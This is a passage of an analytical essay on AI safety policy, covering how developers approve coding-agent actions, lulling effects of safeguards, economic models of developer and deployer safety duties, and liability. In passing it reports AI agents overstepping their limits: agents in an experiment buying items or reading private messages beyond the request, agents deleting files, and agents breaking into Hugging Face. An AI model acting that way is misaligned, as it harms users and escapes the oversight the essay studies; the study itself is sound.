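Independent surveys also find that people often approve requests quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share varied by kind of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners,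 of whom 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% admitted that they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their care in such surveys. Still, 77% of the practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to pay more attention to riskier requests.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards.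 Those who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review.

User review sometimes fails because approval prompts give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything its author wrote into it.

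Suppliers could therefore make users' review more valuable by describing an action's effects. There is a hint of this in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. If so, the supplier's control and the user's would be complements.

Experienced users may also be replacing approval of each action with watching the agent and interrupting it when something goes wrong. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which newcomers automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the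 experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People who supervise this way aren't necessarily careless, though an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

Workplace controls are common but incomplete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers restricted what their agents could access, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. Without a log, an employer that discovers damage may be unable to tell whether an employee or an agent caused it. Anthropic lets administrators fix the approval mode for a whole organisation, so employers can stop staff from loosening it.

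### How much carelessness would cancel a safeguard

These figures show that people often review badly, but not that safeguards are the reason. The claim that protection makes people careless is older than AI. In 2005 Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against making internet providers pay for security failures because this "would erode Internet users' focus on self-awareness and self-help". In *What You Don't Know About Internet Security Will Definitely Hurt You*, Chong (2013) replied that users had little such focus to begin with. She cited a survey of about 350,000 people in which 40% of adults didn't update their software when prompted.

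How much this matters depends on how careful people were to begin with. Suppose people's own care stops a share *u* of harmful events. A new safeguard stops a share *s*, but people relax, and their care now stops only a share *u*′ of what gets past it. The safeguard still reduces harm if

(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*′) < 1 − *u*.

Suppose people's care alone stops 80% of 1,000 harmful events, so 200 get through. A safeguard that stops half of the events that care misses would cut this to 100 if people stayed as careful as before. If their care then stopped only 60%, 200 would get through again, and the safeguard would have no net benefit. Below 60%, more events would get through than without the safeguard.

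When the safeguard is better than people's own care (*s* greater than *u*), it can't backfire in this way even if people stop trying altogether. The safeguard was better in Anthropic's test, where the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910. Carelessness is a more serious problem where people are good at protecting themselves and the safeguard is mediocre. It can also spread to products that have no safeguard, as one economist believed had happened with medicine bottles.

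### Child-resistant caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the rule had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisonings among children. Meanwhile, the trend in poisonings from painkillers shifted sharply upwards.

His explanation was that parents had become less cautious. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others put bottles within a child's reach because they thought the caps were childproof. The same parents became careless with medicines that the rule didn't cover. The previous example produces this pattern if parents' care falls from 80% to 60%. A cap that stops half of poisonings then leaves the aspirin rate unchanged, while poisonings from bottles without the cap double from 200 to 400.

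The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the rule, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines had prevented about 700 child deaths. Later studies by Gregory Rodgers, a CPSC economist, also found that the caps saved lives.

| | Viscusi | CPSC staff |
|---|---|---|
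| Outcome | Poisonings, most of which children survive | Deaths |
| Products | Aspirin, and related products with and without caps | Aspirin and oral prescription medicines |
| Method | Looks for a shift in the trend after 1972 | Compares the death rate with a projection of what it would have been without caps |
| Result | No fall for aspirin, and a rise for other painkillers | Death rates up to 45% below the projection |

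Both findings could be true. A child who struggles with a cap may eventually open it but swallow fewer pills before a parent arrives. The number of poisonings would then hold steady while deaths fell. Poisoning counts also depend on whether parents report an incident, and a child who swallowed two tablets counts the same as one who swallowed fifty. Deaths are harder to miss and matter more, but they are rare, so random variation from year to year makes a trend harder to measure.

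Each method has trouble isolating the effect of the caps. Viscusi's trend could reflect something else that changed after 1972, such as growing sales of painkillers other than aspirin. He acknowledged in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* that nobody could separate the rule's precise contribution from other shifts in behaviour during the 1970s. He also inferred from the poisoning figures that parents had become careless, and such figures are weaker evidence than observations of what parents did.

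CPSC's projection accounted for the general fall in accidental child deaths, changes in how much medicine people consumed, and a decline in deaths from overdoses given as treatment. Some of the lives it attributes to the caps may still have been saved by other improvements specific to poisoning, such as better emergency treatment. The agency was also evaluating a rule that it administered. Applying its largest estimated reductions (0.88 deaths per million children for aspirin and 1.27 for prescription medicines) to some 17 million young children for 19 years gives about 700, the agency's figure, so that figure may be near the top of the plausible range. In *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), which announced the estimate, the agency wrote that the caps "may have saved" these children.

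CPSC's study doesn't refute Viscusi's claim about unprotected products, because it didn't count deaths from them. But the caps probably saved lives on balance, even if some parents did become less careful. The estimate of 700 lives saved works out at about 35 a year. In 1989, 55 American children under five died from accidental poisoning with medicines or household chemicals of any kind, so lulling would have had to cause nearly two-thirds of those deaths to cancel the gain that year.

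### Seat belts

Economists have argued about the same question in road safety since 1975, when Sam Peltzman proposed that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Seat belts are a good test because they protect only the people inside the car, so if belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists would die. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this using data on belt use in each US state and how it changed when states made belts compulsory. Greater use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant sign that drivers became more careless.

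This is stronger evidence than the studies of medicine caps, because states passed their laws at different times and Cohen and Einav could compare states. It also fits James Hedlund's 2000 review, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises. Hedlund concluded that people sometimes offset safety measures, depending on whether they notice the measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

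These conditions suggest that people who supervise AI agents are more likely to become careless than people targeted by fraud. Someone using an agent knows about its automatic check and gets work done faster by relying on that check. The target of a romance scam never sees the chatbot refuse the scammer's request, so he has little reason to become less careful unless news reports convince him that AI companies have the problem under control.

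### Experiments with AI

The closest thing to a direct test with AI is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

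| | Asked every time | AI model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive requests approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All excessive actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules ended up with less protection. Most chose "ask" (31 of 35 for spending), then said yes when the agent asked. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, a lulling effect. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

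Yan cautions that the experiment can't show why they approved more. People who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the remaining requests came from more permissive people. That can't explain the whole gap, because the bottom row counts every excessive action, including those a rule blocked, and still shows 60% against 40%. But the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when, and Yan added some people to the third group later without random assignment. Comparing the first two groups comes closer to what happens when a supplier adds a safeguard, but the gap between them was only six points, which could easily be chance in groups of 34 and 44.

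Experiments on labels for AI-generated content give clearer evidence of something like lulling. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed news posts to 1,354 people, varying whether the claim was true and whether the image was AI-generated. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, but more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. It also made people more doubtful of true claims shown with labelled images. Many people seem to have treated the label as a judgment on the claim, although it described only the image.

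Researchers had already seen this with fact-checking labels and called it the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when people have been told how the labelling works. As in Viscusi's claim about unprotected painkillers, the harm comes from the items without the safeguard. A label that catches only some AI images could therefore make the fakes it misses more believable.

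Labels have less effect on what people do with the content. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy arguments were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative British sample, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labels that warned of misleading content were better suited to discouraging people from sharing falsehoods than labels that only identified content as AI-generated.

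Tools that help people check an AI's answers can increase trust without improving judgement. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who had an AI checking aid accepted more of the AI's answers than people who had only the source document, but were no more accurate overall.

These label and checking experiments measure whether people believe or rely on something false, not whether a chatbot's refusals make its users more reckless or make people easier to defraud. Researchers could test the second possibility by telling a random half of a bank's customers that AI companies now block most scam messages, then sending all the customers a harmless imitation scam and comparing how many in each group reply.

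## Whether a safety duty on one company makes another do less

Companies, like people who supervise AI agents, may take less care when they expect someone else to prevent harm. Many AI products involve a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a deployer, which adapts it. If the law makes the deployer responsible for the product's safety, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the deployer. Two recent economic models of this supply chain differ on whether the product can end up less safe as a result.

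Benjamin Laufer, who helped develop one of these models, compares the problem to food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks, since the restaurants would inspect everything anyway. Laufer's AI example is software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer of the underlying model can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the model, so both need to do some of the safety work.

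### A developer and a deployer that share revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game in which a developer first gives its AI model an amount of safety *a*. The deployer sees this and adds *b*, so the finished product has safety *a* + *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue in fixed proportions. Each company pays for its own safety work, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

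The full model also lets both companies invest in performance. In the simplest case, work on performance doesn't affect the cost of safety, so the safety part can be solved separately. With all the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and equal shares of revenue, the profits from safety are

developer: ½(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

deployer: ½(*a* + *b*) − *b*²

The deployer, which moves last, gains half a unit of revenue from each extra unit of safety, at a marginal cost of 2*b*. It therefore chooses *b* = 0.25, however much the developer has done. The developer anticipates this and, by the same calculation, chooses *a* = 0.25. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. These units have no real-world meaning, so only the comparisons matter.

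### How a weak rule can lower safety

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to have safety of at least 0.49 and places no duty on the developer. The product already exceeds this floor, but the floor changes what happens if the developer stops investing. Without it, the deployer would add only 0.25, so the product's safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer would lose a lot of revenue. With it, the deployer would have to provide the full 0.49 itself, replacing nearly all the lost safety.

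The developer therefore cuts its investment to zero. The deployer adds 0.49 by itself, which costs it 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it barely profits from selling the product. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245 because it saves the whole cost of its safety work and loses only a little revenue. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and lower floors within that range do more damage. With a floor of *f*, the developer earns ½*f* if it does nothing, which beats 0.1875 when *f* is above 0.375. The deployer stays in business as long as ½*f* is at least *f*², so *f* can be no more than 0.5. Just above 0.375, the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A floor of 0.30 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its investment.

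How wide the range of floors that backfire is depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the developer gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. If it gets 80%, the range starts at about 0.30. A developer with a larger share has more to lose from an unsafe product, so it does more of the safety work without a rule and can shift more of that work to the other company once a rule is in place.

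Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, there is always some weak safety floor on the deployer that backfires. This holds even if safety and performance interfere with each other to some extent. But if the companies would invest nothing in safety without a rule, a floor can't make things worse.

The model made news when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it on July 20, 2026. One headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), is broader than the result. In the model, a weak rule backfires only if it falls entirely or mainly on the deployer, and a rule that binds only the developer never backfires.

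### Floors on both companies

The next table compares several rules in the same example, counting only profits from safety. The deployer's floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it.

| Rule | Developer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
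| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum safety standard for the deployer alone doubles the product's safety. The developer also invests a little more than it did without the rule, because otherwise the deployer would drop out and neither company would earn anything. But the developer invests only enough to keep the deployer in business, and it takes all the profit. If both companies must meet a minimum standard, the product is just as safe as with the deployer's standard alone, and both earn more than they did without any rule.

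Companies can gain from rules that only restrict their choices, because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the developer and the deployer agree to contribute 0.50 each. Once the developer has done so, the deployer earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. In the second case the developer is left with 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't contribute 0.50. A law that binds both companies makes the agreement credible, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. Each company would pay up to 0.0625 for such a law. A contract with enforceable safety terms might achieve the same thing, but Laufer and colleagues leave other kinds of contract to future work.

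Floors on both companies can still backfire if the developer's is too low. With a floor of 0.49 on the product, the developer will cut back unless its own floor is at least about 0.24, which is almost what it would invest voluntarily. If the developer's floor were 0.10, it would invest exactly 0.10 and leave the deployer to add 0.39.

Laufer and colleagues also give an example with one developer and three deployers in different fields, such as healthcare, law and finance. A single weak safety floor on the deployers makes all three products less safe. A floor on the developer makes all three slightly safer, since they all use its model. Floors on both keep that improvement and also make the least safe product safer.

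### When the developer earns more by making deployers' work cheaper

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In its model, one developer serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and such accidents cost the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training makes accidents rarer, although each extra piece of training data helps less than the one before.

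The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee for using its model. The agencies then decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers. Accidents cost the developer nothing directly, but it still invests in safety because a safer model saves the agencies money, and it can collect part of this saving through higher fees.

Each agency aims for a particular total amount of safety and adds whatever the developer hasn't supplied. Suppose this total is 100 units and the developer supplies 40, so each agency adds 60. If the law requires products to have at least 90 units, nobody changes anything. If it requires 120, each agency adds 80, or less if the developer supplies more. Tsoy proves that, in his theoretical model, a minimum safety requirement for deployers never reduces the developer's investment. A very strict requirement may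 still make agencies stop using the developer's AI, because complying would cost more than using it saves them.

Rules on the developer have a smaller effect on safety than in Laufer's model. If the law makes the developer supply 70 units, each agency cuts its own contribution from 60 to 30, and each product's total stays at 100. This is crowding out, as in Varian's total-effort case, but it isn't necessarily bad. With ten agencies, the industry now pays for 370 units of safety work instead of the earlier 640 (40 from the developer and 60 from each agency). The saving would be smaller if, as Tsoy assumes, a developer's general training data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own data. To make products safer, the rule would have to require more than 100 units from the developer. In Laufer's model, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so any extra investment by the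 developer makes the product safer by the same amount.

Tsoy also finds that without regulation, the developer may invest too little in safety, even from the industry's point of view. All ten agencies benefit from a safer model, but the developer collects only part of what each one saves. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain separately. A moderate rule on the developer can solve this problem, and it raises the industry's total profit as long as the agencies still do some safety work themselves. Companies therefore have a reason to want some regulation in both models, although the two models reach different conclusions about weak rules on deployers.

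### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer's simplified quadratic costs and to the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. But changing only how the developer gets paid removes the backfire from the earlier example, even with the same quadratic costs and a single deployer.

Suppose that, instead of agreeing in advance to split the revenue, the two companies bargain over a fixed fee after the developer has done its safety work. The fee gives each company half of the product's revenue minus the deployer's safety costs. Once the fee is agreed, the deployer keeps any extra revenue, so without a legal rule it adds 0.50 to safety rather than 0.25. The developer still adds 0.25, which brings final safety to 0.75. Now suppose the law sets a floor just below that level.

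| | Equal split agreed in advance | Fee bargained after the developer invests |
|---|---|---|
| Final safety without a rule | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Floor on the deployer | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Developer's profit if it still invests 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Developer's profit if it invests nothing | 0.245 | 0.096 |

If the two companies agree in advance to split revenue equally, the developer gets half no matter how much the deployer spends on safety. If they bargain afterwards, a deployer facing a large bill for safety work will pay the developer a much lower fee. The developer therefore bears half the cost of the safety work it leaves undone, so it keeps investing. A safety floor of 0.90 would make it raise its investment from 0.25 to 0.30, because its work would then save the deployer even more.

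Laufer and colleagues tested whether bargaining would prevent the backfire, using 49,686 simulated games with various floors and revenue shares. The companies negotiated their shares after learning about the rule but before doing any safety work. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods. A share agreed at that stage can't reward the developer for later safety work or punish it for doing none.

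The risk that a safety duty on one company makes another do less therefore depends on their contract. A company that negotiates a price for a finished model is closer to the deployers Tsoy describes, while one that promises the developer a share of future revenue is closer to those Laufer describes. Tsoy argues that competition from other developers or from open-weight models would mostly lower the developer's fees, without changing how much it invests if it stays in the market.

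Tsoy's result also depends on deployers knowing how safe the model is. A small travel agency can't test a model's safeguards the way FAR.AI did. If it can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, it won't pay more for the safe one. The developer would then have little reason to invest in safety, whether or not the law regulated the agency. Requiring developers to disclose test results could therefore make duties on deployers more effective, because deployers could use the results to choose a model or negotiate its price.

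### How well the models describe misuse

Both models describe companies that obey the law and respond to profits, and neither includes a malicious user. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that can cover any kind of harm, while Tsoy deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. The models can predict how much safety work companies will do, but not whether a fraudster will get around it or move to another product.

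Both also assume that safety attracts customers or saves money. Safeguards against misuse often do neither, because most of the people they protect aren't customers. If customers in Laufer's example valued safety a tenth as much, the product would reach a safety level of only 0.05 without rules, and only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 would backfire. A floor of 0.10 on the deployer would double the product's safety even if the developer stopped contributing, as long as the deployer earned enough from the product's performance to stay in business.

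A weak rule against misuse is therefore less likely to backfire if companies would do little without it, but it is also less likely to benefit them. In the original example, both companies gain from an equally shared floor that brings the product's safety to between 0.50 and 1.50. If customers value safety a tenth as much, any shared floor above 0.15 costs both companies money, so they would have more reason to oppose it. However, some developers invest heavily in misuse safeguards, as Anthropic did before it released Fable 5, so they have work they could leave to another company.

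Another doubtful assumption is that a deployer can replace safeguards the developer leaves out. A dating app can check its members' identities, but it can't remove knowledge of pathogens from a model it rents. If the product's safety depended on the smaller of the two efforts, as in Varian's weakest-link case, the deployer couldn't meet any safety floor if the developer did nothing, so the developer would have to do its part or lose the revenue. Free riding is therefore more likely with safeguards that either company could provide, such as a filter on the model's answers. In both models, deployers can also only increase the AI's safety, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI can reduce it.

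Neither model measures what companies do. Laufer describes his as "not a measure of any existing law", and Tsoy assumes regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Researchers could check whether developers spent less on safety after a law on deployers took effect. But developers publish little about this spending, and they usually sell the same model in places with different laws.

### Which companies the laws bind

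Curl and Rozenshtein report that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. These laws cover subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making systems, so we can infer little from their number about who has to do what. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers need to work out which of their earlier ideas still suit general-purpose models, and to use constraints across the whole supply chain.

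The table sorts four important laws by the company they bind. One of them, New York's RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027.

| Law | Main duties on developers | Main duties on deployers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models; for the most capable ones, also test for and reduce serious risks | Manage risks, test products and allow human oversight in high-risk uses | Developers: since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026. High-risk products: from December 2027 or August 2028 |
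| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report critical incidents | None | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | None | From January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | None, unless the developer runs a companion chatbot itself | Maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide; tell users who might be misled that the chatbot is an AI | Since January 2026 |

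The EU AI Act calls a company that builds an AI application a "provider", and an organisation that uses the application in its work, such as a hospital, a "deployer". The hospital also has duties, so the Act regulates three layers of the supply chain. In the table, as in the two models, "deployer" instead means the company that builds the application.

### Which laws come closest to the risky case

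SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the opposite of the risky case, because they bind developers but not deployers. In Laufer's model, such a rule can't reduce safety. In Tsoy's, deployers might do less, but the finished product would be no less safe. Both laws also differ considerably from the floors in these models, since they let each developer write its own safety plan instead of setting a level that every AI model must reach. The laws may do little if those plans are undemanding. They also provide only half of the commitment Laufer and colleagues describe, because a developer that invests more still can't count on deployers to do their share.

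The EU AI Act binds both companies, as Laufer points out, but not yet at the same time. Legislators postponed the duties on high-risk products from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. So for now, the Act's main safety requirements fall on developers. The delay leaves some products with weaker protection, but it doesn't create the problem that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

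That problem could arise once the later duties apply. Developers of the most capable models have to test them and reduce serious risks, but developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation, and part of that requirement is waived if the model is open-weight. A company that builds hiring software on a smaller model would face detailed safety requirements, while the model's developer would face few. This resembles the example in which a developer with a floor of 0.10 left most of the work to the deployer.

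This is less worrying because the EU's requirements for high-risk products may demand more than companies would do voluntarily, and requirements above that level don't backfire in either model. Developers also generally have to tell companies that build on their AI models what those models can and can't do. This should help those companies avoid a poorly protected AI model or pay less for it. In Tsoy's model, developers care about safety because their customers respond this way.

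Of the four laws, SB 243 looks most like the risky case, though it mainly protects users from harm to themselves rather than preventing misuse against others. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on a rented model has to comply, while the model's developer does not. The developer might put less work into how its model handles conversations about suicide, expecting its customers to deal with them.

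But some of the largest chatbot companies build their own models. If one of their services counts as a companion chatbot, the same company is both developer and deployer, so it can't leave the safety work to another company. California is also only part of the market. Suppose Californian deployers bring in a tenth of a developer's revenue and face a safety floor of 0.49 in Laufer's model, while deployers elsewhere face none. The developer, which makes one model for everyone, would cut its safety investment from 0.25 to 0.225. Safety would fall to 0.49 in Californian products and to 0.475 elsewhere, where no law makes deployers fill the gap. However, the cut would raise the developer's profit by less than 0.1%, so even a slight concern for its reputation would probably prevent it.

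Duties to report incidents also fall mostly on developers. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office as well as the public after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Public disclosure helps regulators and, unlike a confidential report to them, also lets deployers demand repairs or switch to another model.

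Weak laws could also affect what legislators do next. They might make further regulation seem normal, or they might lead people to think the existing rules are enough. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a June 2026 forum post, finds the evidence unclear on which effect is larger. It treats SB 53 and the RAISE Act as weak, but argues that supporters of stronger rules lose little by endorsing them, because neither bill was competing with a stronger one. If legislators are likely to pass only one modest law, the results of the two models support putting it on developers. In both, a modest rule on developers at worst leaves safety unchanged, whereas in Laufer's model a modest rule on deployers can leave products less safe than no rule would.

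## Whether liability adds to regulation or weakens precautions

The EU AI Act and SB 53 set rules for companies to follow before anything goes wrong. Liability applies afterwards and makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it. A company that expects to pay for harm it causes has a reason to take precautions even if no official specifies them, so some people want liability instead of regulation.

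In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale made this argument, and another investor, David Sacks, promoted it. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, replied that aviation has both liability and regulation and needs both. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says the same of cars, drugs and finance. But having both doesn't prove that an industry needs both. Economists have been trying to work out since the 1980s when using both works better than using one.

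### When one tool is enough

Regulators rarely know how dangerous each company is, so a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability can fail for other reasons, since a company may never be sued or may be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded from this that neither tool is necessarily better and that using both is generally best.

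Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favoured using both, but because of uncertainty about negligence. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it can't be sure beforehand how much care the court will require. A safety standard can correct the resulting mistakes about how much care to take. They found that a government using both should set the standard lower than if it used the standard alone.

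Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both arguments. He pointed out that in the model by Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone can always produce the ideal precautions, so liability is unnecessary. Shavell's result depends on courts repeating a mistake they could correct. If victims manage to sue only half of the companies that harm them, for example, courts could double the damages so that companies would expect to pay the right amount on average.

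An example shows how much of the case for using both tools remains if courts do this. Many companies would each have one accident a year without precautions. Half would cause $20 million of harm and half $80 million, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Removing a share *x* of the risk costs a company $50*x*² million. Ideally, the less dangerous companies would remove 20% of their risk and the more dangerous ones 80%, and precautions and accidents together would cost an average of $33 million per company. The best single standard would require every company to remove 50%, and the average would be $37.5 million.

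Schmitz proves that when all companies are equally rich, combining liability with a standard is no better than using the better of the two alone. If every company has $100 million in assets, liability alone achieves the ideal, and adding a standard could only make the less dangerous companies take too many precautions. If every company has $30 million, the standard alone is best, and adding liability would change nothing because the fear of losing $30 million wouldn't make any company remove more than 30% of the risk.

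Now let half the companies have $10 million and half $100 million, whatever harm they might cause.

| Policy | Average cost of precautions and accidents |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | $39.3 million |
| Standard of 50% alone | $37.5 million |
| Liability and a standard of 50% | $36.4 million |
| Liability and a standard of 40% | $36.0 million |

The standard controls the poor companies, which have little to lose in court, and liability pushes the rich, dangerous ones up to 80%. The best standard is lower than before because the rich, dangerous companies no longer depend on it and because it still makes rich companies that pose little danger overspend. Schmitz therefore gives the same advice as Kolstad and colleagues, but for a different reason.

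This argument for using both liability and regulation seems relevant to AI companies, which range from start-ups to some of the richest firms in the world. But Schmitz assumes that a company's wealth is unrelated to how much harm it could cause. The developers of the most capable models tend to be rich, so liability should work better on them than his model implies, at least for harms they could afford to pay for.

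His objection to Shavell is less convincing for AI-assisted fraud. If victims could rarely trace a scam to a particular chatbot, courts would have to multiply the damages enormously in the traced cases to make up for the untraced ones. Unless courts are willing to do that, many suppliers will pay too little, and Shavell's original reason for adding regulation still holds.

### When victims can protect themselves

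In all three of these models, only the company can prevent the accident. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) considers victims who can also reduce their exposure, and harms, such as death or serious injury, that money only partly compensates. It finds that regulation can allow courts to demand more care than they could without it.

For example, suppose a company can spend nothing, $10 million or $26 million on safety, and the chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm is then 50%, 33% or 10%. Victims recover only half their losses, and only if the company was negligent. A court would like to require $26 million, since that gives the lowest total cost. But a company that spends nothing expects to pay $25 million in damages, so it would rather be negligent than spend $26 million. If a regulation forces it to spend at least $10 million,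 being negligent costs it that $10 million plus $16.5 million in expected damages, so it prefers to spend $26 million and meet the court's standard.

Once the company has done so, victims bear any remaining losses, which gives them a reason to be careful too. The regulation in this example requires less than the court does, as D'Antoni and Tabbach conclude it should. This also fits existing legal doctrine, under which breaking a safety rule can prove negligence but obeying it doesn't prove that a company was careful enough.

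Under Ball's proposed shield for certified developers, courts could no longer require more than the certifier's standard in most misuse cases. This matters less if that standard is already high.

### What happened in models of software security

The same questions came up earlier for software that hackers exploit. Software companies have mostly avoided liability, partly because, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains, they disclaim it in the contracts that users have to accept. A reader pointed out in a comment on Hyperdimensional that such contracts don't settle what a negligent developer owes to an injured stranger. Most targets of AI misuse are strangers who never signed a contract with the developer.

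*The Law and Economics of Software Security* (Hahn and Layne-Farrar, 2006) describes earlier proposals to divide liability between developers and users, or to let developers reduce their liability by issuing fixes. Hahn and Layne-Farrar, whose research Microsoft helped fund, doubted that broad intervention was justified, because many business users already had fairly strong reasons to protect themselves.

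*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses a formal model to compare three policies. The software vendor must either compensate users for losses from attacks, pay part of the cost of installing patches, or meet a government security standard. The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. The table gives the results when vendors have time to improve their products.

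| Policy | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for users' losses | Can increase security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Liability for patching costs | Making the vendor pay everything can be best for this policy | Making it pay part is the best policy if patching is fairly cheap, but ineffective if patching is expensive |
| Security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than sharing patching costs if patching is fairly cheap |

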